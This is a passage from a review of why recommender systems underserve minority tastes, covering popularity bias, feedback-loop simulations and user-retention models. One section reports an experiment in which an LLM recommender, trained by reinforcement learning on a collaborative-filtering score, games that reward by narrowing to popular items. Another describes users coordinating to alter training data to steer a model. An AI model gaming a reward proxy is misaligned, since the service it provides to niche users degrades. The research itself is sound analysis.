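The number of participants matters, and more is not always better. The table gives the results for different numbers, with α still at 1.6.

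| Majority users who rate C at 0.9 | Second singular value | The eight get | The two get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | A | A |
| 1 | 1.63 | A | C |
| 4 | 1.66 | A | C |
| 5 | 1.56 | A | A |
| 8 | 1.02 | C | C |

One participant is enough. With five, A and C appear to share so many fans that a single pattern covers most of the table, and the recommender drops the second pattern. With all eight, C looks more popular than A, and it recommends C to everyone.

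Fedorova and colleagues prove that a boost works under certain conditions and give a procedure for calculating a suitable rating. The conditions are stricter than necessary, since they never hold in this example even though the boost works with one to four participants. The procedure also requires estimates of α and of the strength of the majority's patterns, which users of a real platform could only guess. The guarantee covers only people whose sole interest is the boosted item, so other minority users still get popular items.

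The platform also benefits because more users get items they like. If it values engagement for its own sake, it gains the participants' extra clicks too. The participants, however, spend time on things they don't want.

### The Goodreads experiment

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads, using a language model as the recommender. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on the histories of 85,238 readers of young-adult fiction. The prompt listed up to 25 of a reader's most recent interactions from before 2015, followed by four books published in 2015. The model had to pick the two books that the reader had added to a shelf; the other two were random.

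On 21,310 other readers, the model got at least one book right 98.8% of the time and both right 66.9% of the time. Random guessing would get at least one right 83% of the time and both right 17% of the time, so the 66.9% figure is a better guide to what the model had learned.

They then chose ten little-read books by ten authors and looked at test readers who had shelved one of them. This time the two wrong options were books by popular authors. Across the 149 cases, the model picked the little-read book 47 times (32%), whereas random guessing would have picked it half the time. The model had learned to prefer popular books so strongly that it did worse than chance for these readers.

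To simulate collective action, the researchers altered the training data of 80% of the readers who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books. For each participant, they replaced the less popular of the two shelved books with one of the ten target books. They also added earlier books by one, three or seven of the target authors to the participant's history, and trained a new model on each version of the data.

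| Target authors added to each history | Target book picked, out of 149 | Both books right, all test readers | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 47 | 66.9% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 145 | 64.8% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 145 | 65.1% | 98.7% |
| 7 | 142 | 64.0% | 98.6% |

The gain for niche readers was very large. Fedorova and colleagues describe the loss in overall accuracy as minimal, which is true of the last column. But the share of readers for whom the model got both books right fell by 1.8 to 2.9 percentage points, and 2.9 points is about 620 test readers.

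The experiment does not show whether the new models had learned who likes the target books. The target-book test included only readers who had shelved one, so a model that picked these books for everybody would have done just as well. The alteration also removed a real, less popular book from each participant's training answers, so it may have harmed readers of other niche books. And 80% participation is far more than a protest movement could expect. Fedorova and colleagues think smaller groups would also succeed, but they did not train models to check.

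The original model's poor results for niche readers resemble the theorem's prediction, but they could have a different cause, because a fine-tuned language model doesn't compress a table by dropping its weakest patterns. Popularity in the training data is an obvious candidate.

### Popularity in the patterns and in the loss

Spectral studies examine the singular values and patterns of the scores that a trained model produces. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained three kinds of model on three datasets and compared the strongest pattern with a list of how many interactions each item had. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are exactly proportional, was above 0.98 in nearly every case. In the six-user film table it is 0.99.

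The models also amplified the skew in their data. On Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular fifth of items had 86.3% of the interactions, but a matrix-factorisation model gave them over 99.7% of its recommendation slots. More than 63% of the slots went to just 0.6% of the items.

Lin and colleagues attribute this exaggeration to two things that make the first pattern too dominant. One is having too few dimensions, the values that the model stores for each user and item, because their number limits how many patterns it can hold. When the researchers reduced the dimensions of a model trained on MovieLens, its recommendations shifted towards popular films. The other is that the first pattern grows quickly during training and the others slowly, so popularity bias is severe at the start and declines as training continues. Many of the weaker patterns were still far from their final strength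 when training ended, so even a model with plenty of dimensions can behave as if it had few.

Their proof that the first pattern matches popularity assumes that item popularity follows a power law, in which a few items have very large counts and most have very small ones. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (Lyubinin, 2025) extends the result to any distribution of popularity. It also derives an upper limit on how closely a model's scores can align with the first pattern, so popularity can't always fully explain those scores.

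Whether a model misses minority tastes depends on how much weight the later patterns retain. A close match between the first pattern and popularity doesn't by itself show that the model misses them. In the film table the match is nearly perfect, yet the model recommends the silent film to Eve as soon as it keeps a second pattern.

The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is another source of popularity bias. It usually adds up errors over all interactions, so an item with 1,000 clicks affects it far more than an item with ten. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) reports that the size of each training update to an item's stored values is directly proportional to the item's popularity. Popular items also have large and varied audiences, so the updates push them in a common direction, while each niche item moves in its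 own direction. The paper finds that popularity becomes the main axis along which the model arranges its items.

When a model has too few dimensions or too little training time to fit every user's history, the weights in the loss largely determine whose tastes it represents badly. With unlimited dimensions and training time, it could fit every history whatever the weights.

### Feedback that the log never recorded

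A blank cell in the log can mean that a user disliked an item or never saw it. A model that treats blanks as zeros will learn to predict that minority users don't want items they have never come across.

Fedorova and colleagues show that a few missing ratings can be enough to make a recommender miss minority tastes. Their recommender observes some of the cells in a table and fills in the rest with the lowest-rank table that fits. If the observed cells include no positive rating of a minority item from a minority user, the sparsest such table gives every minority item a score of zero for everyone. Other tables of equally low rank may exist, so this result isn't inevitable, but the sparsest one takes the least space to store.

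In the paper's example of ten users and ten items, two minority users each like one item that nobody else likes. Their tastes disappear if the recommender misses two particular cells out of the 100 user-item pairs. The chance of missing both is about 25% if it observes half of the cells at random, and about 81% if it observes a tenth. Real recommenders don't observe cells at random, and one that already favours popular items is even less likely to try those two.

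### Telling the causes apart

The three causes respond differently to intervention, so an analyst can change one thing at a time and measure the result for each group.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Add dimensions and train for longer | The minority's accuracy rises and the majority's holds steady |
| Weights in the loss | Keep the dimensions fixed and count the minority's errors more heavily | The minority's accuracy rises at little cost to the majority |
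| Missing feedback | Show a sample of the group some items chosen at random | People pick certain items far more often than the model predicted |

Adding dimensions without training for longer can give a false negative, because weaker patterns take longer to learn. With too many dimensions, the model starts to reproduce the log instead of generalising from it. The analyst should try a range of sizes and find the one at which each group's accuracy on hidden data is highest. If the minority's accuracy peaks at a much larger size than the overall average does, the developers have probably chosen a size that suits the majority.

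Reweighting can also show that a model has too few dimensions. In the example with items A and C, suppose the model has room for only one pattern. Counting the errors of C's two fans up to four times as heavily changes nothing. Beyond four times, the model replaces A's pattern with C's, which improves accuracy for C's two fans and reduces it for A's eight. If the majority's accuracy falls sharply as the minority's rises, the model probably lacks room for both patterns. The same caution applies to the resampling experiment described earlier, which changes the balance between groups in a similar way.

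Adding dimensions or reweighting can't recover a preference that the log doesn't reflect. An analyst can start by counting how often the system showed the group items outside the mainstream. A very low count makes missing feedback a plausible cause but doesn't prove that the group would have wanted those items. Testing on held-out clicks from the same log can't show this either, because the old system's choices shaped those clicks too. To find out, the system has to deliberately show people items it normally wouldn't and record their responses.

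A model often misses minority tastes for more than one reason. A system that rarely shows niche items collects few clicks on them, so they carry little weight in the loss, and a small model then fails to learn the weak pattern that remains. Fixing one cause may have no visible effect until another is also fixed, so the analyst may have to try fixes in combination.

### Do language-model recommenders avoid the problem?

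Language models can read descriptions and reviews, so they don't depend only on who clicked what. A language model could match Eve with a silent film that nobody on the service has watched. This should help when feedback is missing, especially for new items and users with short histories.

*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that recommenders built on language models can still inherit popularity bias from interaction data, and that they also have their own sources of bias. The text used to train a language model may contain far more about mainstream and culturally dominant works than about local or niche ones. The wording of the prompt, the order in which it lists the candidates and the method of generating the answer can also change what the model recommends.

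Many fairness tests for these systems alter a user's stated age or gender in the prompt and check whether the recommendations change. Ma and colleagues caution that a change isn't necessarily unfair, since it may reflect a real difference in preferences. Like other demographic comparisons, these tests reveal little about people with unusual tastes. At the start of 2026, there was little evidence on general-purpose chatbots, and *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) described popularity bias in ChatGPT as largely unexplored.

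The clearest recent evidence on why models miss minority tastes comes from an experiment by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Amazon purchase histories, then used reinforcement learning to make it favour recommendations that a separate collaborative-filtering model scored highly for each user.

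On beauty products, with 15,750 test users, the number of different items that the language model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. Its hit rate, the share of users whose next item was among its top ten, barely changed. The collaborative-filtering model was not limiting this variety, because it put 3,407 different items first when it ranked the catalogue directly for the same users.

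Li and colleagues suspected that models miss minority tastes because of the part of the score that doesn't depend on the user. They split each score into the item's average over many users and the amount by which this user's score differed from that average. If a bestseller averages 5 and scores 5.5 for Eve, the difference is 0.5. If a niche item averages 1 and scores 3 for Eve, the difference is 2. The niche item therefore ranks above the bestseller by difference, even though its full score is lower. They trained separate models on each part, and trained others on different rewards for comparison.

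| Reward used in training | Different items ranked first | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 0.0851 |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 0.0849 |
| Rule based on the correct next item | 1,659 | 0.0876 |
| Full collaborative-filtering score | 837 | 0.0843 |
| Item's average only | 32 | 0.0318 |
| Difference from the average | 1,830 | 0.0813 |

Random rewards had almost no effect, and rewarding the correct item widened the range of items ranked first, so reinforcement learning itself did not cause the narrowing. Training on the averages alone left only 32 items in first place. Subtracting the averages from the full score more than doubled the range and slightly reduced accuracy.

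The narrowing also harmed some users much more than the overall hit rate suggests. Li and colleagues trained models on two product categories, using two ways of encoding items for each. Across these four settings, training on the full score reduced the hit rate by between 9% and 56% for users whose next item was of middling popularity. Subtracting the averages didn't always undo the narrowing. In one setting with sports products, the number of items ranked first fell from 840 to 169, and the correction brought it back only to 699.

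## Simulating what happens when a system learns from its own recommendations

When a model misses a minority's tastes, the feedback loop could make the error grow with each retraining, leave it unchanged or correct it. Platforms rarely let outsiders experiment on live users, and most trials are too short to cover many retrainings. Researchers therefore simulate the loop, using real recommendation models and artificial users.

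### How a simulation works

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a recommender on the first six months of real purchases.
2. For each later day, take the customers who really bought something and have them buy the same number of items in the simulation. For each item, the customer either picks from the recommender's top 20 or chooses without it. The probability of picking from the list is the adoption rate.
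3. Add the simulated purchases to the log.
4. Retrain the model at the end of each month, and continue for 24 months.
5. Repeat the whole run at other adoption rates, including zero.

A run with an adoption rate of zero shows what would have happened without the recommender. Live trials can't provide as clean a comparison because, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, people in the control group are still affected by the choices of people who get the recommendations. Simulated runs avoid this problem because each has its own population and log.

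The weak point of these simulations is the rule that determines what artificial users pick. When customers in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation ignore the recommendation list, they choose from a set that the researchers decided would be 40% bestsellers, 40% items the customer has often bought before and 20% items the customer has never bought.

Some choice rules leave users no freedom. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020), simulated users accepted every recommended film and rated it exactly as the model predicted. Diversity, measured as the average distance between films using 1,128 descriptive tags, fell from 6.75 to 6.30 within ten rounds. The users had about 94 real ratings each, and every round added 100 predicted ones, so after one round more than half of a typical user's history consisted of the model's own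 predictions. The result is weak evidence about people who can ignore a recommendation.

### More alike, but no better served

In 2018, Chaney and colleagues ran a simulation without real data, inventing 100 users with fixed tastes and adding ten new items at each step. The paper gives the length as 1,000 steps, although the phases it describes add up to 100. Four of the six recommenders were realistic: a popularity list, a matrix-factorisation model, a content filter that matched items' attributes to users' profiles, and a social filter that used the choices of a user's contacts. The other two were a random recommender and an "ideal" one that was given everyone's true tastes.

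Users knew roughly how much they would enjoy each item, but they also favoured items near the top of the list. An item at rank 10 had to look about 6.3 times as appealing as the item at rank 1 before a user would choose it.

To measure homogenisation, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one whose profile in the model was most similar. They computed the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number that either had consumed. Two users with ten items each and five in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers then subtracted the same pair's index under the ideal recommender, since people with similar tastes should consume some of the same items anyway.

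When Chaney and colleagues trained the models only once, overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step, it kept rising above that level under all four realistic recommenders, without a matching gain in users' enjoyment of what they consumed. The users who lost the most enjoyment relative to the ideal recommender tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that these may be minority users whose tastes the model's few dimensions can't represent, but they did not define a minority group and test this.

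The homogenisation result depends on how the researchers paired users. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes. This difference, one line out of hundreds in the code, reversed the finding for matrix factorisation and content filtering, which made users less alike than the ideal recommender did.

Both definitions are reasonable, but they measure different things. Users with similar profiles in the model will get similar lists, so pairing them is likely to show high overlap. Pairing users by true taste shows whether people who are alike end up with the same items, which the ideal recommender should achieve best. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which doesn't depend on the model's profiles, and still found more overlap than under the ideal recommender. This makes their finding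 about the whole population more convincing than the one about nearest neighbours.

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) reproduced the original pattern with the original pairing, averaging across 400 trials where Chaney and colleagues had used ten. The replication is less independent than it looks, because they worked from the published description, tried many interpretations of its ambiguous details, and kept the one that came closest to the original results.

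### Do women's histories drift further than men's?

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ran the loop for 20 rounds on the MovieLens dataset with a million ratings. Their minority group was women, so it was defined by demographics rather than taste. Women made up 1,709 of the 6,040 users and supplied about a quarter of the ratings. Simulated users chose only from the recommended list and were more likely to choose higher-ranked films. The study included no run without recommendations.

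The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the mix of genres in each user's history moved from its starting point. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. For a user whose films were half drama and half comedy, a shift to 60% drama gives a value of 0.02, and a shift to 90% gives 0.51.

Women's histories drifted further than men's under all three models (a popularity list, a nearest-neighbour model and a matrix-factorisation model). Mansoury and colleagues describe the difference as significant but show it only in a chart, without giving its size. The women's genre mix also moved towards that of the whole original population, while the men's moved slightly away from it. The researchers say this happened because men supplied most of the ratings, so the recommended films were mostly ones that men had rated.

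Part of the difference may arise because men had rated more films, 174 on average compared with 144 for women. If each round adds one film, the simulated films make up 10.3% of the average man's final history and 12.2% of the average woman's. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of that share, so it would be about 40% larger for women even if both groups' new films differed equally from their old ones.

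History length is probably not the whole explanation. Mansoury's dissertation, *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), reports that under the nearest-neighbour model women got less accurate recommendation lists than men with histories of the same length. Repeating the simulation with everyone's history cut to the same length would show how much of the drift remains.

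Mansoury and colleagues also modelled how popularity builds up. If the log contains D ratings and a round adds K more for films whose average popularity exceeds the log's by θ, the log's average popularity rises by Kθ/(D + K). With a million ratings and one new film for each of 6,040 users, one round raises the average by only 0.6% of θ, but 20 rounds raise it by about 11% of θ. This result depends on recommended films always being more popular than those in the log. That was true for all three models in the simulation, but it might not hold for a recommender designed to counter popularity bias.

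### Local music in large and small countries

Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, grouped 11,776 Last.fm users by country and tracked how much they listened to artists from their own country. Each of 100 simulated rounds added one track from a user's top ten recommendations to their listening history, slightly favouring higher-ranked tracks. At the start, local artists accounted for 18% of the average user's tracks. The table shows the change in that share by the end, as a percentage of its starting value in each country, for three of the six models.

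| Country | Users | Local tracks | Neural model (NeuMF) | Nearest-neighbour model (ItemKNN) | Graph-based model (LightGCN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,582 | 39,614 | −3.3% | −1.5% | −3.1% |
| Germany | 805 | 6,793 | −33.6% | +5.6% | −3.4% |
| Finland | 420 | 2,260 | −35.0% | +16.0% | −0.8% |
| Poland | 1,040 | 1,709 | −46.7% | +28.5% | +12.3% |
| Japan | 101 | 1,796 | −66.5% | +18.7% | +10.0% |

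Under the neural model, American users kept nearly all of their local music, while Japanese users lost two thirds of theirs. Polish users outnumbered German users but lost more of their local music, perhaps because the catalogue had only a quarter as many Polish tracks as German ones. A group can have many members and still be poorly represented in the data. All of the changes under the neural model were statistically significant. Of the changes under the other two models, only Poland's increase under the nearest-neighbour model was significant.

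The neural model was also inaccurate, with an NDCG of 0.08 in the first round compared with 0.26 for the nearest-neighbour model. Lesota and colleagues ran every model on default settings, so a better-tuned version might have preserved more local music.

The nearest-neighbour model left the overall shares of local and American music almost unchanged, but it changed individual users' country mixes more than the other four personalised models did. Some users must have gained local music while others lost it, so the changes cancelled out in the average. This study also had no run without recommendations, so it can't show how users' listening would have changed without them.

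### Two years of shopping and listening

In February 2026, the same team published a larger version of the Amazon simulation. It added Last.fm listening data and tested eight recommenders over 24 monthly rounds, with adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They ran each combination five times and used real behaviour to estimate each user's willingness to explore. Items in the Amazon data are product categories such as coffee, not individual products.

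They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, where a higher value means less diversity. It is the average difference between all pairs of values, divided by twice their mean. It is 0 when every item sells equally well and approaches 1 when a single item in a large catalogue has all the sales. If some items share all the sales equally and the rest sell nothing, the coefficient is 1 minus the fraction that sell. They calculated the collective Gini coefficient from the total sales of every item in the catalogue. For the individual one, they used how often a user bought each item in their own history, then averaged the coefficients over users.

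On Amazon, the collective coefficient generally rose with adoption. It rose most under SpectralCF, a graph-based model, from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. That is like going from 29% of items sharing all the sales equally to only 5%. In a sample of items under this model, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Users also became more alike, with the average Jaccard index more than doubling under SpectralCF and two other models, BPR and DCN-V2.

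Before the simulation began, these three models already had the narrowest recommendations on Amazon, covering 2% to 7% of items, compared with 39% to 71% for the other five. Accuracy was a poor guide, since BPR was the third most accurate of the eight. Coverage is easy to compute from one set of lists, so it may be a useful early warning, although eight models is a small sample.

The effects were much weaker in music. On Last.fm, the collective coefficient changed little with adoption, and the average overlap between users rose by 15% at most. SpectralCF's lists covered 57% of items, the most of any model. DCN-V2's lists covered the fewest, at 7%, and produced the largest increase in overlap. The researchers attribute the weak effect on overlap to sparser data, since Last.fm users had fewer items in common to begin with.

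### The diversity paradox

The 2025 version found that as adoption increased, individual diversity rose, while collective diversity fell under most models. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. An invented example with four users and four products shows how both can happen at once.

| User | Purchases without recommendations | Purchases with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 A, 1 B | 5 A, 5 B |
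| 2 | 9 B, 1 C | 5 B, 5 A |
| 3 | 9 C, 1 D | 5 C, 5 A |
| 4 | 9 D, 1 A | 5 D, 5 A |
| Total | 10 of each | 20 A, 10 B, 5 C, 5 D |

Each user's purchases become more even, so the individual coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0. But three of the four users branch out to the same product, so total sales become less even and the collective coefficient rises from 0 to 0.31.

Users 3 and 4 also get about half as much of their favourite product as before. This is a gain in diversity by the individual coefficient, but if these users really preferred C and D, it is crowding-out. A rise in individual diversity is therefore not evidence that a recommender serves minority users well.

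Winecoff and colleagues describe a similar split in an earlier simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar. Recommendations kept each user's consumption from narrowing over time but made users more like one another.

### Comparing end states and following a run over time

In the 2026 study, individual consumption after 24 months was generally more even in runs with high adoption rates. The difference was slight on Amazon and large on Last.fm. Within each run, however, individual diversity fell over time in both datasets, under every model and at every adoption rate. This table uses invented numbers to show the same pattern.

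| Individual Gini coefficient | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Users never follow the list | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Users always follow the list | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the last month, users who follow the list consume more diversely than those who don't, with a coefficient of 0.50 compared with 0.60 (lower means more diverse). But they consume less diversely than they did in the first month, when their coefficient was 0.40.

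Comparing the runs' final values shows what difference the recommender made over the two years, which a platform needs to know when deciding how prominently to display recommendations. Following one run over the two years shows whether people's consumption became less evenly spread, whatever the reason. A platform that wants to know whether its users' consumption is narrowing needs to do this, and also needs a run without recommendations to show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

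The study's conclusion that the apparent gains in individual diversity are illusory goes too far. The simulated adoption rates included zero, and the coefficient rose along a similar path at every rate. If diversity falls about as much when nobody follows the recommendations, the recommender can't be the main cause. It mostly changed the level from which diversity declined.

The measure itself may produce some of the decline. Suppose a customer buys coffee every month, along with one product they have never bought before. After two months, the purchase counts are 2, 1 and 1, and the Gini coefficient is 0.17. After 24 months, the counts are 24 for coffee and 1 for each of 24 other products, and the coefficient is 0.46. By this measure the customer's purchases have become much less diverse, although half of them were new every month.

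The coefficient excludes items the user has never bought, so it measures how evenly people spread their purchases, not how many different items they buy. Gains in the end-of-run comparisons therefore do not necessarily mean that users found new items. Under SpectralCF on Last.fm, users' listening became more even mainly because they spread it differently over tracks they already knew. Counting new items each month would distinguish this from discovery.

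### How much weight simulations can bear

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. Comparing two runs that differ only in adoption rate isolates the recommender's influence within the simulation. The size of the effect on a real platform is much less certain. Pappalardo and colleagues caution that simulations rely on strong assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected outcomes.

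The results of the Amazon simulations can depend heavily on the set-up. In Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 version, SpectralCF and BPR only moderately increased the overlap between users, but in the 2026 version they were among the most homogenising models. Between the two versions, the researchers changed how much past data the models trained on, changed how they set users' willingness to explore, and selected new model settings, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. A developer should repeat the simulation on their own data before picking a model from either ranking.

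The finding that recommenders concentrate consumption on popular items is better supported. The effect appeared with film ratings and Amazon purchases under most models, using different choice rules, but was weaker and less consistent with music. Evidence that minority users fare worse is more limited. It comes mainly from the MovieLens and Last.fm simulations that grouped users by gender and country, and neither included a run without recommendations.

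The 2026 study included such a run but did not report results for minority users separately. The 2025 version did divide customers into groups, but by how much they bought rather than by taste. Diversity among the tenth who bought least hardly changed with adoption, and Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that the models had too little data on these customers to influence them.

The missing analysis would be straightforward to add because the 2025 framework is open source. An analyst could label users with niche tastes before the first round, then measure after each round how much of their consumption still comes from the items they originally preferred. Rerunning the simulation with the same users and an adoption rate of zero would show how much of any loss the recommender caused. Repeating the analysis with two or three different choice rules would show whether the result depends on how users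 are assumed to choose.

Even then, the simulation's artificial users would keep buying or listening on schedule however bad their recommendations were. Real minority users might use the service less or leave, and so supply less data. Simulations that keep everyone active could therefore underestimate crowding-out.

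## Estimating which users will leave

In a retention model, users can leave when a system serves them badly, which the simulated shoppers and listeners could not do. The model can show whether a small difference in service between two groups will fade or grow, but not how real users behave, and platforms have published little about that.

### How a small lead grows

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed a simple model in which the number of users in a group next round depends on how many stay and how many arrive:

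next round's users = this round's users × ν(loss) + new arrivals

The retention function ν gives the share of a group's users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises. At each round, the developers retrain the model on the users present, minimising the average loss.

In one example, one group of users wants the model to output −1 and the other wants +1. The model gives everyone the same output, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that output and what the user wants. Average loss is lowest when the output is the mean of what all users want. Retention is e^(−loss).

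With equal groups, the output is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and about 37% of users stay each round. If 316 people join each group per round, both groups remain at 500. If chance makes the split 520 to 480, the output moves to 0.04. The larger group's loss then falls to 0.92 and the smaller group's rises to 1.08. The larger group keeps 39.8% of its members and the smaller one keeps 33.9%, so after new arrivals the split is about 523 to 479. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

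| Round | Larger group | Smaller group | Share of larger group that stays | Share of smaller group that stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 480 | 40% | 34% |
| 1 | 523 | 479 | 40% | 34% |
| 10 | 561 | 454 | 45% | 29% |
| 20 | 700 | 402 | 59% | 20% |
| 30 | 1,229 | 351 | 82% | 9% |

When the two groups are nearly equal in size, the gap between them grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round. If one group is δ users above 500, ordinary departures reduce that excess to δ/e. The shift in the output helps the group retain more users, which adds 2δ/e and brings the excess to 3δ/e.

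By round 30 the service has 58% more users than at the start, and its average loss has fallen from 1.00 to 0.69. The minority group levels off at about 322 users, but only because 316 new members arrive each round, and almost none of them stay for a second. Neither the overall figures nor a count of active minority users would show that the service is failing nearly everyone in that group.

### When an equal split is unstable

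New arrivals bring the groups closer to equal size, because equal numbers join each group and replace people who leave. Differences in retention make the group sizes diverge. An equal split is unstable when the effect of retention is stronger than the effect of new arrivals.

Hashimoto and colleagues express this condition with two numbers. The first measures how much a group's loss can rise when the mix of users shifts slightly. The second is the share of users who leave each round, multiplied by the number of groups and divided by how sharply retention falls as loss rises. The split is unstable if the first number is larger, as it is in the example, where the numbers are 4 and about 3.4.

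Harsher reactions from users don't always make a lead grow faster. If retention were e^(−2 × loss), only 14% of users would stay each round at equality, and the growth factor would be 5/e², or 0.68. A lead would shrink by about a third each round because newcomers would make up most of the population. If retention were e^(−0.1 × loss), about 90% would stay and a lead would still grow by 9% per round. A lead can therefore grow even on a service with loyal users who react only mildly to bad recommendations.

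The type of loss also matters. If the model minimises absolute error, its best output is the median, which jumps to +1 as soon as the +1 group outnumbers the other by one user. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can make the equal split stable in that case.

The two groups in these examples want opposite things, but instability can also occur when one model could serve both. In a simulated classification task, Hashimoto and colleagues added 1,000 new users to each of two groups every round. A single decision boundary was accurate for both groups, and the model at first learned one close to it. Random variation then made one group slightly larger, and the model began to fit that group more closely. On most runs, the other group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds.

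The calculation assumes that every user gets the same output, which is extreme because a recommender can usually give different users different lists. This assumption resembles the earlier case of a model with room for only one pattern. The calculation applies less as a recommender becomes better able to separate its users.

### When newcomers resemble the people already there

In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, the number of people joining each group stays the same as the group grows or shrinks. De Pasquale and colleagues describe an example in which it changes. A platform has 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in the other. Members of the first group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and members of the second have a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none leaves, and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer's chance of belonging to each group equals that group's current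 share of users.

If every user faces these same chances each round, the expected size of the first group falls from 495 to 470 after one round, 263 after ten and 112 after twenty. If half of all newcomers came from each group regardless of who was already there, the lower retention rate would only reduce the first group to about 455. Most of the decline therefore depends on the assumption that existing users affect who joins, and the example includes no data on how strongly they do. The assumption seems plausible for a service that people join through friends, and less so for one that advertises widely.

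In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), Pagan, Baumann and colleagues call this process a sampling feedback loop, because the system's decisions change which people it later collects data from. They distinguish it from a loop in which everyone stays but the system records feedback only on what it chose to show. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because more exploration can fill gaps in an active user's history but can't reach someone who has left the app for good.

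Their simulation, the source of De Pasquale and colleagues' example, gave users different levels of interest in a single item, averaging 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The platform recommended the item only to users whose predicted interest was above 0.5, and the rest left. The less interested group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and then stayed there.

The group stopped shrinking because the remaining members liked the item, but they were no longer typical of their group. An analyst who measured recommendation quality for these 89 people would find that the platform served them well, and a satisfaction survey would probably show the same. The analyst would have to include the people who had left to see the problem.

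### Conditions under which both groups stay

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) proves that once a group's share of users starts to fall, it keeps falling. The proof assumes that when one group's share grows, its retention improves and the other group's gets worse. It also assumes that the groups' starting sizes are proportional to their arrival rates and that both groups grow at first, as on a new service. If the two groups have equal retention from the start, their shares don't change.

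A fairness rule can therefore stabilise the groups if it equalises whatever makes people stay. In the example with 520 and 480 users, if the developers require equal loss for both groups, the output returns to 0, each group keeps 37% of its members, and the next split is about 507 to 493. The gap shrinks from 40 users to 15, and average loss rises by less than 0.2%.

A fairness rule may not keep minority users if it equalises something other than what makes people leave, so choosing the right rule requires knowing why they leave. Zhang and colleagues show that common fairness criteria, such as giving both groups the same rate of positive decisions, can let the difference in group sizes keep growing. For example, a platform might show minority and majority users the same number of new items and still lose minority users because the items suit them poorly.

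Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, study a model with some personalisation. It classifies each user as mainstream or niche from the user's features and shows matching items. Users in a group visit more often when the model classifies them correctly and less often when it misclassifies them. The model learns much faster than users change their habits.

If the features of the two groups are different enough, both groups stay whatever their sizes. If the features overlap, the niche group starts to leave once the majority's share of users exceeds a threshold. In one simulation, the threshold was 35%. When the favoured group made up half of all users, the other half eventually stopped visiting. When it made up a quarter, both groups stayed.

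The threshold also moves as visiting habits change. In another simulation the two groups were the same size and the threshold began at 53%, so both visited more often at first. The threshold then fell to 49%, and the niche group stopped visiting. A team that sees both groups visiting more often in the first few months cannot assume that this will continue.

The model is unrealistic in that it has only two types of taste and rules out both groups leaving at once, which sometimes happens on real services. Its main lesson is still useful because it links the outcome to something developers can change. Better information about users' tastes can allow both groups to stay, even if the majority remains just as large.

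### Does optimising for retention protect minority users?

Training a recommender system to retain users can make abandoning a group of them part of its strategy. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a system that is given how common each type of user is and what each type likes, but not the current user's type. It recommends one category at a time, and the user stays until the first recommendation they dislike.

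A user who likes each recommendation with probability p gives an average of p/(1 − p) likes before leaving. The paper's example has two equally common types of user and two categories.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of liking category 1 | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Chance of liking category 2 | 79% | 81% | 80% |
| Expected likes if the system always shows category 1 | 19.0 | 0.11 | 9.55 |
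| Expected likes if the system always shows category 2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.01 |

Always showing category 2 serves both types reasonably well. Always showing category 1 yields more than twice as many likes per user, because type 1 users stay for a long time, but 90% of type 2 users leave after the first recommendation. Keinan and Ben-Porat show that always showing category 1 is the best possible policy by their measure, the average number of likes per user.

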